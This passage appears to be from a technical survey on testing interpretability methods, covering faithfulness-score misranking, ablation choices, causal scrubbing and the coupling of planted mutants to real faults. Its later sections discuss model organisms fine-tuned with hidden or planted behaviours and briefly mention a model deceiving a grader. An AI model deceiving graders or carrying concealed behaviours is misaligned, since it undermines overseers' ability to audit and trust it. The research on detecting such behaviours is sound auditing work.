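A mutation analysis often relies on a score such as faithfulness, for example to confirm that a circuit explains the unaltered model or to decide whether it still explains a mutant. That score can also be wrong. To test it, a tester leaves the model unchanged, makes damaged copies of a good explanation, and checks whether the score ranks them below the original. In terms of software mutation testing, the explanation is now the program and the score is the test suite. Gupta and colleagues point out that a protocol for checking circuits is valid only if it can tell true circuits from false ones.

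### Swapping connections in known circuits

Geng and colleagues ran this test on 14 tasks. Four use language models and circuits that people had found in them: indirect objects, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation (Docstring) and predicting the letters of an acronym. The other ten use InterpBench models. The procedure for each task was:

1. Start with the known circuit, such as the 235 connections for Greater-Than.
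2. Remove some connections at random and add the same number from outside the circuit. The swaps range from a single connection to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level.
3. Ablate everything outside each version and compute its faithfulness score, F, on 100 prompts.
4. On 100 other prompts, measure how often each version gives the same answer as the whole model. Call this Q.

The circuits stay the same size because larger circuits usually reproduce more of a model's behaviour. If their sizes differed, a score could rank them well just by reflecting how many connections they have.

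The main faithfulness score uses the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

**F = −(average KL divergence between the whole model's output probabilities and the circuit's)**

**Q = share of held-out answers on which the circuit agrees with the whole model**

For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of completions that name a later year. F *misranks* a pair of circuits if the circuit with the higher Q has the lower F.

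The table shows how often F misranked two altered circuits, depending on what replaced the ablated activations. The figures in brackets are the average difference in Q between the misranked circuits, in percentage points.

| Task | Values from other prompts (resampling) | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
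| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |
| Ten InterpBench tasks, lowest to highest | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

On Greater-Than, the score with zeros did slightly worse than guessing, which would misrank about half the pairs. It also failed on badly damaged circuits. Replacing half the connections in the Greater-Than circuit reduced correct completions from 99.7% to an average of 55.7%. With zeros, F still ranked the damaged version above the original in 26 of 30 cases, so it detected at most 4 of these 30 large faults.

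Errors under resampling were too frequent, but mostly small. On the four language-model tasks, the median misranking lost 1 percentage point of Q. For indirect objects and Greater-Than, that is 3 answers out of 300 (100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement values). Only 12% of the misrankings under resampling lost 5 points or more, compared with 65% under zeros. Some of the small misrankings may be sampling noise, since F and Q come from different prompts.

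Others arise because F and Q measure different things. Suppose the whole model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. A circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 gets the answer wrong, but its KL divergence from the model is only 0.007. Another circuit gives 0.95 and 0.05, which is the right answer with a divergence of 0.69. F ranks the first circuit higher and Q ranks the second higher, even though both scores are computed correctly.

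Changing the scoring formula did not solve the problem. Over all 14 tasks, the misranking rate under resampling was 3.7% for KL divergence, 6.1% for the difference in logits between right and wrong answers, and 5.2% for the difference in their probabilities. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons on the language-model tasks.

Geng and colleagues then compared circuits from four search algorithms, including ACDC and edge attribution patching. Under resampling, F misranked 13.2–24.4% of pairs on the language-model tasks, depending on the algorithm. These rates were higher than for the random swaps, but the average loss was under 2 points for every algorithm. Circuits from the same algorithm tend to be similar in quality, so they are harder to rank, and choosing the wrong one leads to a smaller loss.

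### Why ablation can reverse a ranking

The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from components outside it. Ablating the outside components changes those signals, so the circuit operates under conditions that never occur in the intact model. Geng and colleagues call this *context distortion*.

For example, suppose a component in the circuit outputs ReLU(x + e − 5), where x carries the information for the task and e comes from outside the circuit. If e is 5 on every input, the output is x whenever x is positive. Replacing e with its average or its value on another prompt changes nothing, because both are 5. Replacing it with zero gives ReLU(x − 5), which is 0 for every x up to 5. Zeroing e therefore makes a correct circuit appear broken, and a worse circuit that does not depend on e could score higher.

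To test this explanation, the researchers took 100 pairs of circuits that F had misranked on both sets of prompts. In 53 pairs, both circuits came from a search algorithm, and in the other 47, one was the known circuit. The researchers restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model on the same prompt, then recalculated F. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals, grouped by the component that receives them. A selection counted as a success only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

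This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. These were typically the 17 or so outside connections into a single component. With resampling, 49 of 50 cases were reversed, so signals from real prompts can also distort the context.

The experiment is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking. It is weaker evidence that restoring them makes rankings more accurate in general, because every pair started out misranked and had up to 50 chances to change order. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoration makes a ranking worse. Geng and colleagues also warn that the restored signals may supply information the circuit could not compute itself, so they do not propose restoration as a new score.

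### A yardstick that also uses ablation

Q itself measures behaviour under ablation, because the researchers ran every circuit with the activations outside it resampled. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that replacing activations with zeros ranks circuits very differently from resampling them, but it doesn't prove that resampling is right. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. Their "worse" circuits are worse at matching answers, but aren't necessarily further from the true mechanism.

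There is some evidence that Q is a sensible measure. The known circuits in the InterpBench models scored 97–100%, and the published indirect-object circuit scored 99%. Average Q also generally fell as the researchers replaced more of a circuit. But the published Docstring circuit scored only 34%, and some search algorithms found circuits that scored higher.

There may be no single correct ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros also removes information that is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. To pass this test, the circuit has to determine both that a name is needed and which one. Replacing them with their average values keeps the shared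 information, so the circuit only has to choose the name.

The token-share model shows how the choice of ablation can change the answer key. Its attention layer needs each token's position, which it gets through a direct connection from the input. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling preserves that information and the circuit can omit the connection. Replacing the values with zeros destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. In an earlier study, three circuit-finding methods seemed to make mistakes on this model because they used resampling, while the answer key assumed zeros. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections and matched the key to the ablation, and all three then found the circuit perfectly. An edited explanation that omits this connection is therefore wrong under zeros but correct under resampling.

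Even choices that seem minor can change the score. In the original evaluation, the indirect-object circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated components or connections, which values they substituted, and whether they ablated at every position in the text. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the whole model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. The average of the two ratios, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%.

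Geng and colleagues' results show that changing the ablation changes the order of the circuits' scores as well as the scores themselves. A tester therefore can't compare circuits as if every choice raised or lowered all scores together.

### Whether the original explanation is good enough to damage

A damaged explanation is only a fair test if the original was better. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six known circuits:

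- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the whole model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** after ablating the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the whole model does.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
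|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The other circuits still have some value despite failing. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits, even when the random ones were 90% as large as the whole model. But random circuits are easy mutants to detect, and a score that rejects them may still fail to rank two similar circuits.

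When testing minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Removing one of these connections may produce an equivalent mutant of the explanation, in which case the score need not fall. Compiled and InterpBench models are safer starting points because the tester knows which parts the mechanism needs.

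They also found that on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, ablating only the circuit by resampling did more damage than ablating the entire model that way, which suggests that resampling can mislead. Zero ablation did not have this problem but performed very badly in Geng and colleagues' comparison, so no ablation method is safe by default.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit only lists the parts involved, but many explanations also describe what each part does. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to score such explanations. If an explanation is correct, swapping activations that it implies are interchangeable should not affect the model's performance.

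Suppose a model receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the explanation is right, A's activation on one of these inputs can therefore replace its activation on the other, and C's activation can come from any input.

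The full procedure makes all the permitted swaps at once:

1. Choose an input at random and start from the model's output.
2. For each component that matters according to the explanation, choose a random input on which the component's stated feature has the same value.
3. For the components that do not matter, use their activations on an unrelated random input.
4. Repeat this for the components that feed into the important ones, back to the start of the network.
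5. Run the model with these substitutions and compare its loss (average error) with the original.

The usual score puts the result on a scale where the intact model gets 100% and a model whose outputs have been matched with random labels gets 0%:

**performance recovered = (loss with random labels − loss after swaps) ÷ (loss with random labels − original loss)**

Redwood Research used this to improve an explanation of induction in a small language model. The simple explanation, in which an induction head relies on a previous-token head, recovered 35% of the performance on web text chosen so that induction would often help. The researchers then revised the explanation to let the induction head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added several other routes for information. This version recovered 86%.

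More detailed explanations tend to score lower because they permit more swaps. For a model that checks whether parentheses balance, two pairs of claims recovered 88% and 84%, but all three claims together recovered 72%. The shorter explanations left more of the model unexplained, so their higher scores don't necessarily make them better. Damaged explanations should therefore be as detailed as the original, for the same reason that altered circuits should be the same size.

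*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the score by altering explanations. The model adds four digits in a fixed order, and the altered explanations cover all 24 possible orders. The correct explanation had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels, and the loss grew as more of the order was wrong. Swapping the first two digits did not change the loss, which is the right result because the model adds those two together first, so the swap is an equivalent mutant.

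### A wrong explanation that passes

The same article describes wrong explanations that get perfect scores. In one case, the model adds several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2 to the total. The false explanation is that the model ignores the last number.

If the model did ignore the last number, swapping it would be harmless, so causal scrubbing replaces it with a random 1 or −1. The four possibilities are equally likely:

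| Last number | Number swapped in | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average error is 2 before and after the swaps. Random labels give an average error of about 6, so the false explanation recovers (6 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 100% of the performance. The swaps change the model's output half the time, but the increases and decreases in error cancel out. Swaps can't improve a model that makes no errors, so this problem is more likely when the model does its task badly.

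Comparing the errors input by input would expose the false explanation, because the average size of the change is 1 instead of 0. A comment on the article proposes searching for the permitted swaps that give the explanation its worst score. In this example, always swapping in 1 would raise the average error to 3. A perfectly true explanation would pass this test, but a nearly true one might fail, so a worst-case score is a weaker measure of how wrong an explanation is.

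Redwood Research describes other errors that the method can miss. If two features always occur together in the data, swapping cannot show which one a component detects. An explanation can also score too well if it omits components that work against the behaviour. And if it makes only a single claim about the combined result of a group of components, it can pass whatever happens inside the group. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, for example, the claim that a model tests whether a > b gets a perfect score for a model that tests whether 1/a < 1/b. To distinguish the two, a tester has to break the claim into steps.

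In later comments, one of the method's authors admitted confusion about what a middling score means. Such scores may still be useful for ranking explanations, if tests with altered explanations show that the ranking is correct.

### Mechanistic unit tests

Another weakness of faithfulness scores is that a circuit can score well for one task because it supports many. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it, since circuits for different tasks contain largely the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example.

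One easy way to produce a wrong explanation is to take a circuit for a different task, the same size as the right one, and score it on the task in question. If it scores about as well as the right circuit, the score can't show that the right circuit is specific to its task.

*When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a set of negative controls called mechanistic unit tests. Suppose a researcher claims to have found the part of a model that detects praise, and shows that suppressing it makes the model rate "The film was good" less favourably. The proposal would require four further checks, illustrated here with that example:

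| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| The effect survives irrelevant rewording | It also appears for "The movie was good" |
| It disappears on matched negative cases | It does not appear for "The film was not good" |
| The intervention does little damage elsewhere | The model can still answer questions about geography |
| The mechanism beats cheap alternatives of the same size | Suppressing the same number of arbitrary components works less well |

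The researcher can also vary the strength of the intervention and plot its effect on the target behaviour against the damage elsewhere, a curve the proposal calls a specificity frontier. This serves a similar purpose to reporting a false-alarm rate with a mutation score, because a crude intervention can have a large effect on the target by disrupting everything. A small pilot on the language model distilgpt2 found that evidence from the target behaviour alone could hide failures involving particular words and negation.

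These checks alter the inputs and the intervention rather than the explanation, so they do not measure how well a score ranks similar circuits. They are most useful for finding overly broad explanations, which faithfulness scores can easily miss.

### Checking the score before the main analysis

An unreliable score can make a good interpretability method look bad. Suppose a tester counts a mutant as detected if the new circuit has a higher faithfulness score on that mutant than the old circuit. Even a method that always found the correct new circuit would fail whenever the score misranked the two. The method's mutation score would be about 0.96 at the 4.4% misranking rate for Greater-Than under resampling, and about 0.47 at the 53.4% rate under zeros.

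The tester can look for this problem before altering any models:

1. Choose a model with a known mechanism and write its explanation in the form the score requires. Then check that the translation is faithful. In one InterpBench model, Geng and colleagues had to expand 30 listed connections to 587 to reproduce what the original circuit computed.
2. Make wrong versions of the same size and level of detail, starting with small edits, such as exchanging one connection or swapping the jobs of two heads.
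3. Use the source code or interchange tests to confirm that each edit makes the explanation false. The score under test cannot be the judge.
4. Include some harmless edits, such as exchanging the first two digits in the addition example, to measure false alarms.
5. Calculate how often the score ranks the correct explanation above the wrong ones, and smaller errors above larger ones, separately for each kind of edit and each ablation.
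6. If one ablation works better than the others, confirm this on new edits before adopting it.

If the score fails, the tester can still judge detection another way, such as by checking whether the label for an altered head has changed. But some search algorithms use faithfulness to decide which connections to keep, so a bad score can affect the circuits they return even if the tester never looks at it.

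A score that works on the original model may fail on a mutant, because altering one component also changes the signals other components receive. The check is therefore worth repeating on a few mutants whose new mechanism is known, with the old explanation as one of the wrong versions.

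## Checking whether planted changes stand in for real ones

A mutation score measures how many planted alterations a method detected, but people who use the method want to know how well it will work on unaltered models. The coupling hypothesis is supposed to connect the two. Software engineers have tested it on well over a thousand real faults, but nobody appears to have tested it for interpretability methods.

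### Two readings of the hypothesis

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward wrote in 1978 that test data that can tell a correct program from every version with only simple errors "is so sensitive that it also implicitly distinguishes more complex errors". If complex errors are combinations of simple ones, the hypothesis concerns only mutants, and means that tests which detect single alterations also detect several at once. If they are errors that programmers really made, the hypothesis connects mutants to real faults, which is harder to establish.

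Combined alterations can escape detection only if they mask one another. For example, the function min returns a if a < b and otherwise returns b. Either changing "less than" to "greater than" or swapping the two return values makes it return the larger number, but making both changes leaves the function correct.

A rough calculation suggests that two faults rarely cancel each other out by chance. Suppose a test detects each fault separately, and a program with both is equally likely to produce any of n outputs. One time in n, the output is correct by chance and the test misses the faults. With 256 possible outputs, that happens 0.4% of the time with one test and 1 time in 65,536 with two independent tests. But with a yes-or-no output, a single test misses the pair half the time.

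Jeff Offutt's experiments on small programs, published in 1992, support this. Tests that detected the single mutants also detected nearly all the mutants that combined two or three alterations. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* and treated coupling between simple and complex mutants as already shown.

In neural networks, a method that detects single alterations may still miss pairs of them. Trained models often contain components that compensate for one another, and one alteration can hide another, as mutant C hides mutant A in the token counter.

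### Real faults in ordinary programs

Just and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and made 230,000 mutants of the corrected code. For each fault, they compared a set of tests with and without the one test that exposes the fault. If that test also detected a mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to the mutant. They found at least one coupled mutant for 73% of the faults.

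Some of that success comes from running more code. When the exposing test ran statements that no other test had run, it detected new mutants in 94% of cases, with an average of 28. When it ran no new statements, it did so in 59% of cases, with an average of two.

The researchers examined the 95 uncoupled faults by hand. Stronger versions of existing mutation operators would have covered 25 of them, and new operators would have covered another 7. They could think of no suitable operator for the other 63. In 37 of those, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm, and the fix modified or rewrote it.

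Google has used mutation testing in its code reviews since 2014. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, studied 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For 1,043 of them, mutation testing of the faulty code would have produced a mutant that the existing tests missed but the tests written for the fix detected. A developer who had seen such a mutant might have written the missing test in time to catch the bug.

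Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, set a much stricter standard. They called a mutant strongly coupled to a real fault only if it made exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons. They mutated the lines that developers had changed to repair 144 faults, and 9.92% of the 32,002 mutants met the standard. More than half of the mutants came from one operator, which replaces a function's return value, so the 9.92% depends heavily on that operator.

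| Study | Real faults | What counts as coupling | Faults with a coupled mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | 357, in Java | The test that exposes the fault also detects a mutant that the other tests missed | 73% |
| Petrović and colleagues | 1,502, in four languages | The old tests miss a mutant, and the tests added with the repair detect it | 70% |
| Gay and Salahirad | 144, in Java | A mutant makes the same tests fail for the same reasons | 51.03% |

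### The argument about test suite size

Coupling would be more useful if test suites with higher mutation scores also found more real faults. Just and colleagues found such a correlation, usually moderate or strong. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, attributed the correlation to suite size, since larger suites detect more mutants and more faults. They drew thousands of random test suites for each fault. The correlation was moderate to strong when the suites differed in size, but weak when they were the same size.

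They also found that suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Both results can be true because fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. Suppose a program has 1,000 mutants, and only two are detected by the same tests as a certain fault. Adding a test that exposes the fault raises the mutation score by as little as 0.2 percentage points, while swapping a few unrelated tests might move it by 5. The correlation is then weak, but a tester who keeps writing tests until all the mutants are detected will still write one that finds the fault.

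Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, replied that size is not a confounder and that experimenters should not hold it constant. A tester who aims for a higher mutation score writes more tests, so using mutants is partly what makes the suite larger. Holding the size constant by drawing tests at random also produces suites that nobody would write. They compare ways of choosing tests as the suite grows, and ask whether mutants lead to better choices than code coverage or random selection. They also propose a probabilistic form of coupling, which estimates the chance that a suite detects a given fault if it detects all the mutants.

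Chen and colleagues are right about how developers should choose tests. But an experimenter who wants to know whether mutants provide information beyond test-suite size still has to separate the two effects. The same problem arises when some interpretability methods give much longer explanations than others.

### Real faults in neural networks

The evidence for neural networks is newer and weaker. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) gathered 86 reproducible faults, 19 in training data and 67 in training programs. They made mutants of each corrected version with DeepCrime, which alters the program or data before training, and with DeepMutation++, which edits the trained network.

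Because training varies from run to run, they trained each version five times. For a test input t, let m(t) be the share of runs in which the mutant gets t wrong and the original gets it right, and let f(t) be the same share for the real fault. Their two measures are

**coupling strength = sum of the smaller of m(t) and f(t) ÷ sum of m(t)**

**similarity = sum of the smaller of m(t) and f(t) ÷ sum of the larger of m(t) and f(t)**

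| Input | Mutant, m(t) | Real fault, f(t) | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

In this invented example, the coupling strength is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, and the similarity is 1.0/2.8, or 0.36. Inputs that reveal the mutant usually also reveal the fault, but the fault affects an input that the mutant does not.

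Mutants made before training resembled the real faults more closely than those made by editing trained networks. They had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64, counting ties in their favor. The best operators that act before training had a median coupling strength of about 0.60. Among edits to trained networks, setting neurons to zero did best, at about 0.50, and removing, adding or duplicating whole layers did worst. Similarity was low for all operators, with no median much above 0.25.

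These figures differ partly because coupling strength has a weakness. If a fault is so severe that the network gets everything wrong, every mutant has a coupling strength of 1, whatever the mutant does. Severity may also explain part of the advantage of altering the network before training. DeepMutation++ discarded mutants whose accuracy had fallen too far, so its mutants were mild, while some of the real faults were severe.

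This result is awkward for interpretability, because edits to trained weights take little compute and their effects on the mechanism are the easiest to know. But Ahmed and colleagues compared only which inputs the networks got wrong. Two networks can misclassify the same images for different reasons, so the study doesn't show which mutants have realistic mechanisms. The result is still a reason to include some retrained mutants, if testers can verify the new mechanism.

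### What a real fault would be for an interpretability method

A software fault is a mistake that somebody made by accident. Interpretability has no exact equivalent, but there are two reasonable substitutes.

A *natural change* occurs when ordinary training alters a mechanism. Researchers have the model from before and after the change, much as Just and colleagues had each program before and after its repair. They have to establish what changed independently of the method being tested, for example by ablating every connection in a small network. The method passes if its explanation changes to match.

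The other is a *refuted interpretation*, a published explanation that later work showed to be wrong. The explanation serves as the specification, and the model is a program that does not meet it. A method passes if its results contradict the explanation and fails if they support it. The method that produced the refutation has to be excluded from that case because it would pass automatically.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how *subspace activation patching* can lead to refuted interpretations. In this technique, a researcher runs a model on input B but replaces the part of a component's activation that lies along a chosen direction with its value on input A. If the model then behaves as it would on A, the researcher concludes that the direction carries the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

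The conclusion can be wrong when the chosen direction mixes two others. One varies with the information, but nothing later in the model uses it. The other is dormant, meaning it hardly varies on normal inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

For example, suppose a component outputs two numbers, (u, w). The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but no later component reads it. Later components read only w, which is always 0. The researcher patches from a French text into an English one:

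| Part copied from the French text | Resulting (u, w) | Value that later components read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| u | (1, 0) | 0 |
| w | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction halfway between u and w | (0, 1) | 1 |

Copying either number alone has no effect. The French and English activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the halfway direction is (1, 1). Copying that part sets w to 1, a value it never takes in normal use, and the output changes. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses this component to tell French from English.

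According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the problem also affects larger subspaces. A researcher can add directions that barely vary with the information, and activation spaces have so many dimensions that such directions probably exist.

A careless mutation analysis would miss this fault. Suppose a tester rewires the model so that later components read u instead of w. A search for the direction with the strongest effect returns the halfway direction for the original model and u for the mutant. The method appears to have detected the mutation because its explanation changed, but its explanation of the original was false. The tester would discover the error only by checking the first explanation against the reference mechanism.

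Starting with the model that does use u and disconnecting it would be better. A correct explanation of this mutant would omit the component, but the search still returns a direction. The method therefore fails if the tester requires a correct description, but passes if any change counts as detection.

### Why coupling might hold

Some faults in a method will affect planted and real changes alike. Sixt and colleagues proved that certain attribution methods nearly ignore a network's later layers. Such a method will miss a change to the last layer whether a tester or ordinary training made it. When testers can explain why a method missed a mutant, they can often predict which real changes it will miss.

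Natural changes may also be small. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) mostly adjusts existing abilities, strengthens existing circuits and leaves the weights close to where they started. If so, the fine-tuned model is close to the original, and the competent programmer hypothesis holds for natural changes even though no programmer makes them.

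The software results are encouraging too. Simple mutants matched about 70% of real faults in two large studies, even though real faults are usually more complicated and nobody designed the mutants with those faults in mind.

### Why coupling might fail

The argument from small changes doesn't apply to refuted interpretations. A competent programmer knows what the program should do and gets most of it right, but a researcher explaining a trained model doesn't start out knowing how it works, so the explanation may be far from correct.

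In software, Just and colleagues could find no suitable mutant for some real faults, and the largest group of these were wrong algorithms. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps to check whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one. Interpretability researchers often choose the wrong algorithm too, by assuming that a model adds numbers or tracks grammar in a way that it does not.

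There is also direct evidence that some planted changes are unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues studied 33 language models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They trained 20 of these models and took 13 from earlier studies. They ran each model and the one it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 unrelated texts, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these average differences into words, and added them to the model's activations as it wrote. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. Its differences translated into words like "cat" and "kitty", and adding them made it write about cats.

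An AI agent that had these results and could send each model five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no results from the activations did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. The training texts all share a subject, so the model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time, even when the text is about something else. When they removed this constant signal, all three models they tested did worse on the fine-tuning texts, and two of them did better on ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the signal considerably, and when the two were mixed equally, no agent could reliably name the subject. Some models then learned the planted facts less well. Training a model for general conversation left little or no signal of this kind.

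A method could therefore do well on narrowly trained models by detecting a signal that ordinary training rarely leaves. This objection applies to behaviours planted by fine-tuning but not to mutants made by editing a few weights by hand, because hand edits don't involve training on texts about one subject.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military context, in models with about a billion parameters. They planted each habit with seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often. Even so, most interpretability techniques found the habit much more easily in models trained with some methods than with others.

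The habits were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into data from the model's original training. They were generally harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Otherwise, no training method was consistently the easiest or hardest across habits, techniques and models. If results don't carry over between ways of planting a habit, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to habits nobody planted.

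### Behaviours found in ordinary use

The most relevant evidence on natural behaviours comes from Karvonen and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict the effect of editing a prompt. They chose three tools that read activations, because each had helped investigators find planted behaviours.

Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), starts from real conversations. It samples 30 answers to each prompt, picks out unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to find the cause. For instance, the model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code containing a function randomNum(max, min), and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had caused the error.

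Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour". A claim was true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. An agent saw the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also consult one of the tools up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

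None of the tools improved the predictions for either model studied. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and after an AI model spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool.

The agents used what the tools gave them. For randomNum, the autoencoder's description helped the agent predict that the parameter names were responsible. In other cases the tools' output left out the relevant fact or misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output linked them causally only 0.6% of the time.

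The researchers think planted behaviours are easier to investigate because they add something that doesn't belong. If a model is hiding a secret word, an investigator can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already visible in the prompt.

This gives reason to doubt coupling but doesn't test it cleanly, because the task changed along with the origin of the behaviour. Investigators of planted behaviours had to discover what a model does, while CHIVE's agents had to predict whether a given edit matters. The tools might fail at prediction on planted behaviours too, and running CHIVE on models that have them would settle this. The earlier successes were also uneven, since sparse autoencoders helped little in AuditBench.

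Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do, because some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment. In their summary for Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. More sophisticated behaviour, such as deceiving a grader, may have clearer internal signs. They still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

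Real cases also need answers that are hard to guess. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. In each one, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, so a method that appears to solve such a case may have contributed nothing.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to have scored the same interpretability methods on both mutants and real cases. The experiment could run as follows:

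1. Choose at least ten methods that produce the same type of explanation, such as a list of connections. Ten settings of one algorithm would not do, because they share most of its faults.
2. Score each method on mutants of models with known mechanisms, using several mutation operators and control mutants.
3. Collect natural changes and refuted interpretations, and verify each one without using any of the ten methods. Include cases where training continued but the mechanism stayed the same, to measure false alarms.
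4. Ask the same question about mutants and real cases, and apply the same rule for what counts as detection.
5. Fix the size of the explanations, then compare how the methods rank on mutants and on real cases.

The number of connections a method lists matters here for the reason Papadakis and colleagues gave. Suppose a model has 1,000 connections and an alteration changes one of them. A method that lists 500 connections at random includes the changed one half the time, and one that lists 50 includes it 5% of the time. Ten such methods with lists of different lengths would rank in nearly the same order on mutants and on real cases, even though they all choose connections at random and use no information about the model.

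The objection by Chen and colleagues also applies here. Some methods normally return short explanations, and forcing them to add connections would test something nobody uses. Experimenters could compare all the methods at several fixed sizes, then again at each method's usual size. If the rankings agree only in the second comparison, size probably explains the agreement.

The standard measure of agreement between rankings is the Spearman correlation,

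**ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))**

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. With ten methods, the divisor is 990. Unrelated rankings give a sum of 165 on average, and so a correlation of 0. To be significant at the 5% level, the correlation must reach about 0.65, which means a sum of 58 or less. A typical method could still move by two or three places between the rankings.

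Ten methods is a bare minimum. With ten, an observed correlation of 0.65 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.9. If the true correlation were 0.65, the experimenters would get a significant result only about half the time. With 20 methods, an observed correlation of about 0.45 would be significant.

The number of real cases matters as much. If a method detects half of 20 cases, its detection rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so chance alone would reorder methods of similar quality. With 100 cases, the standard error falls to 5 points. Probably fewer than 100 interpretations have been firmly refuted, so most of the cases would have to be natural changes in small networks, where checking every connection is feasible.

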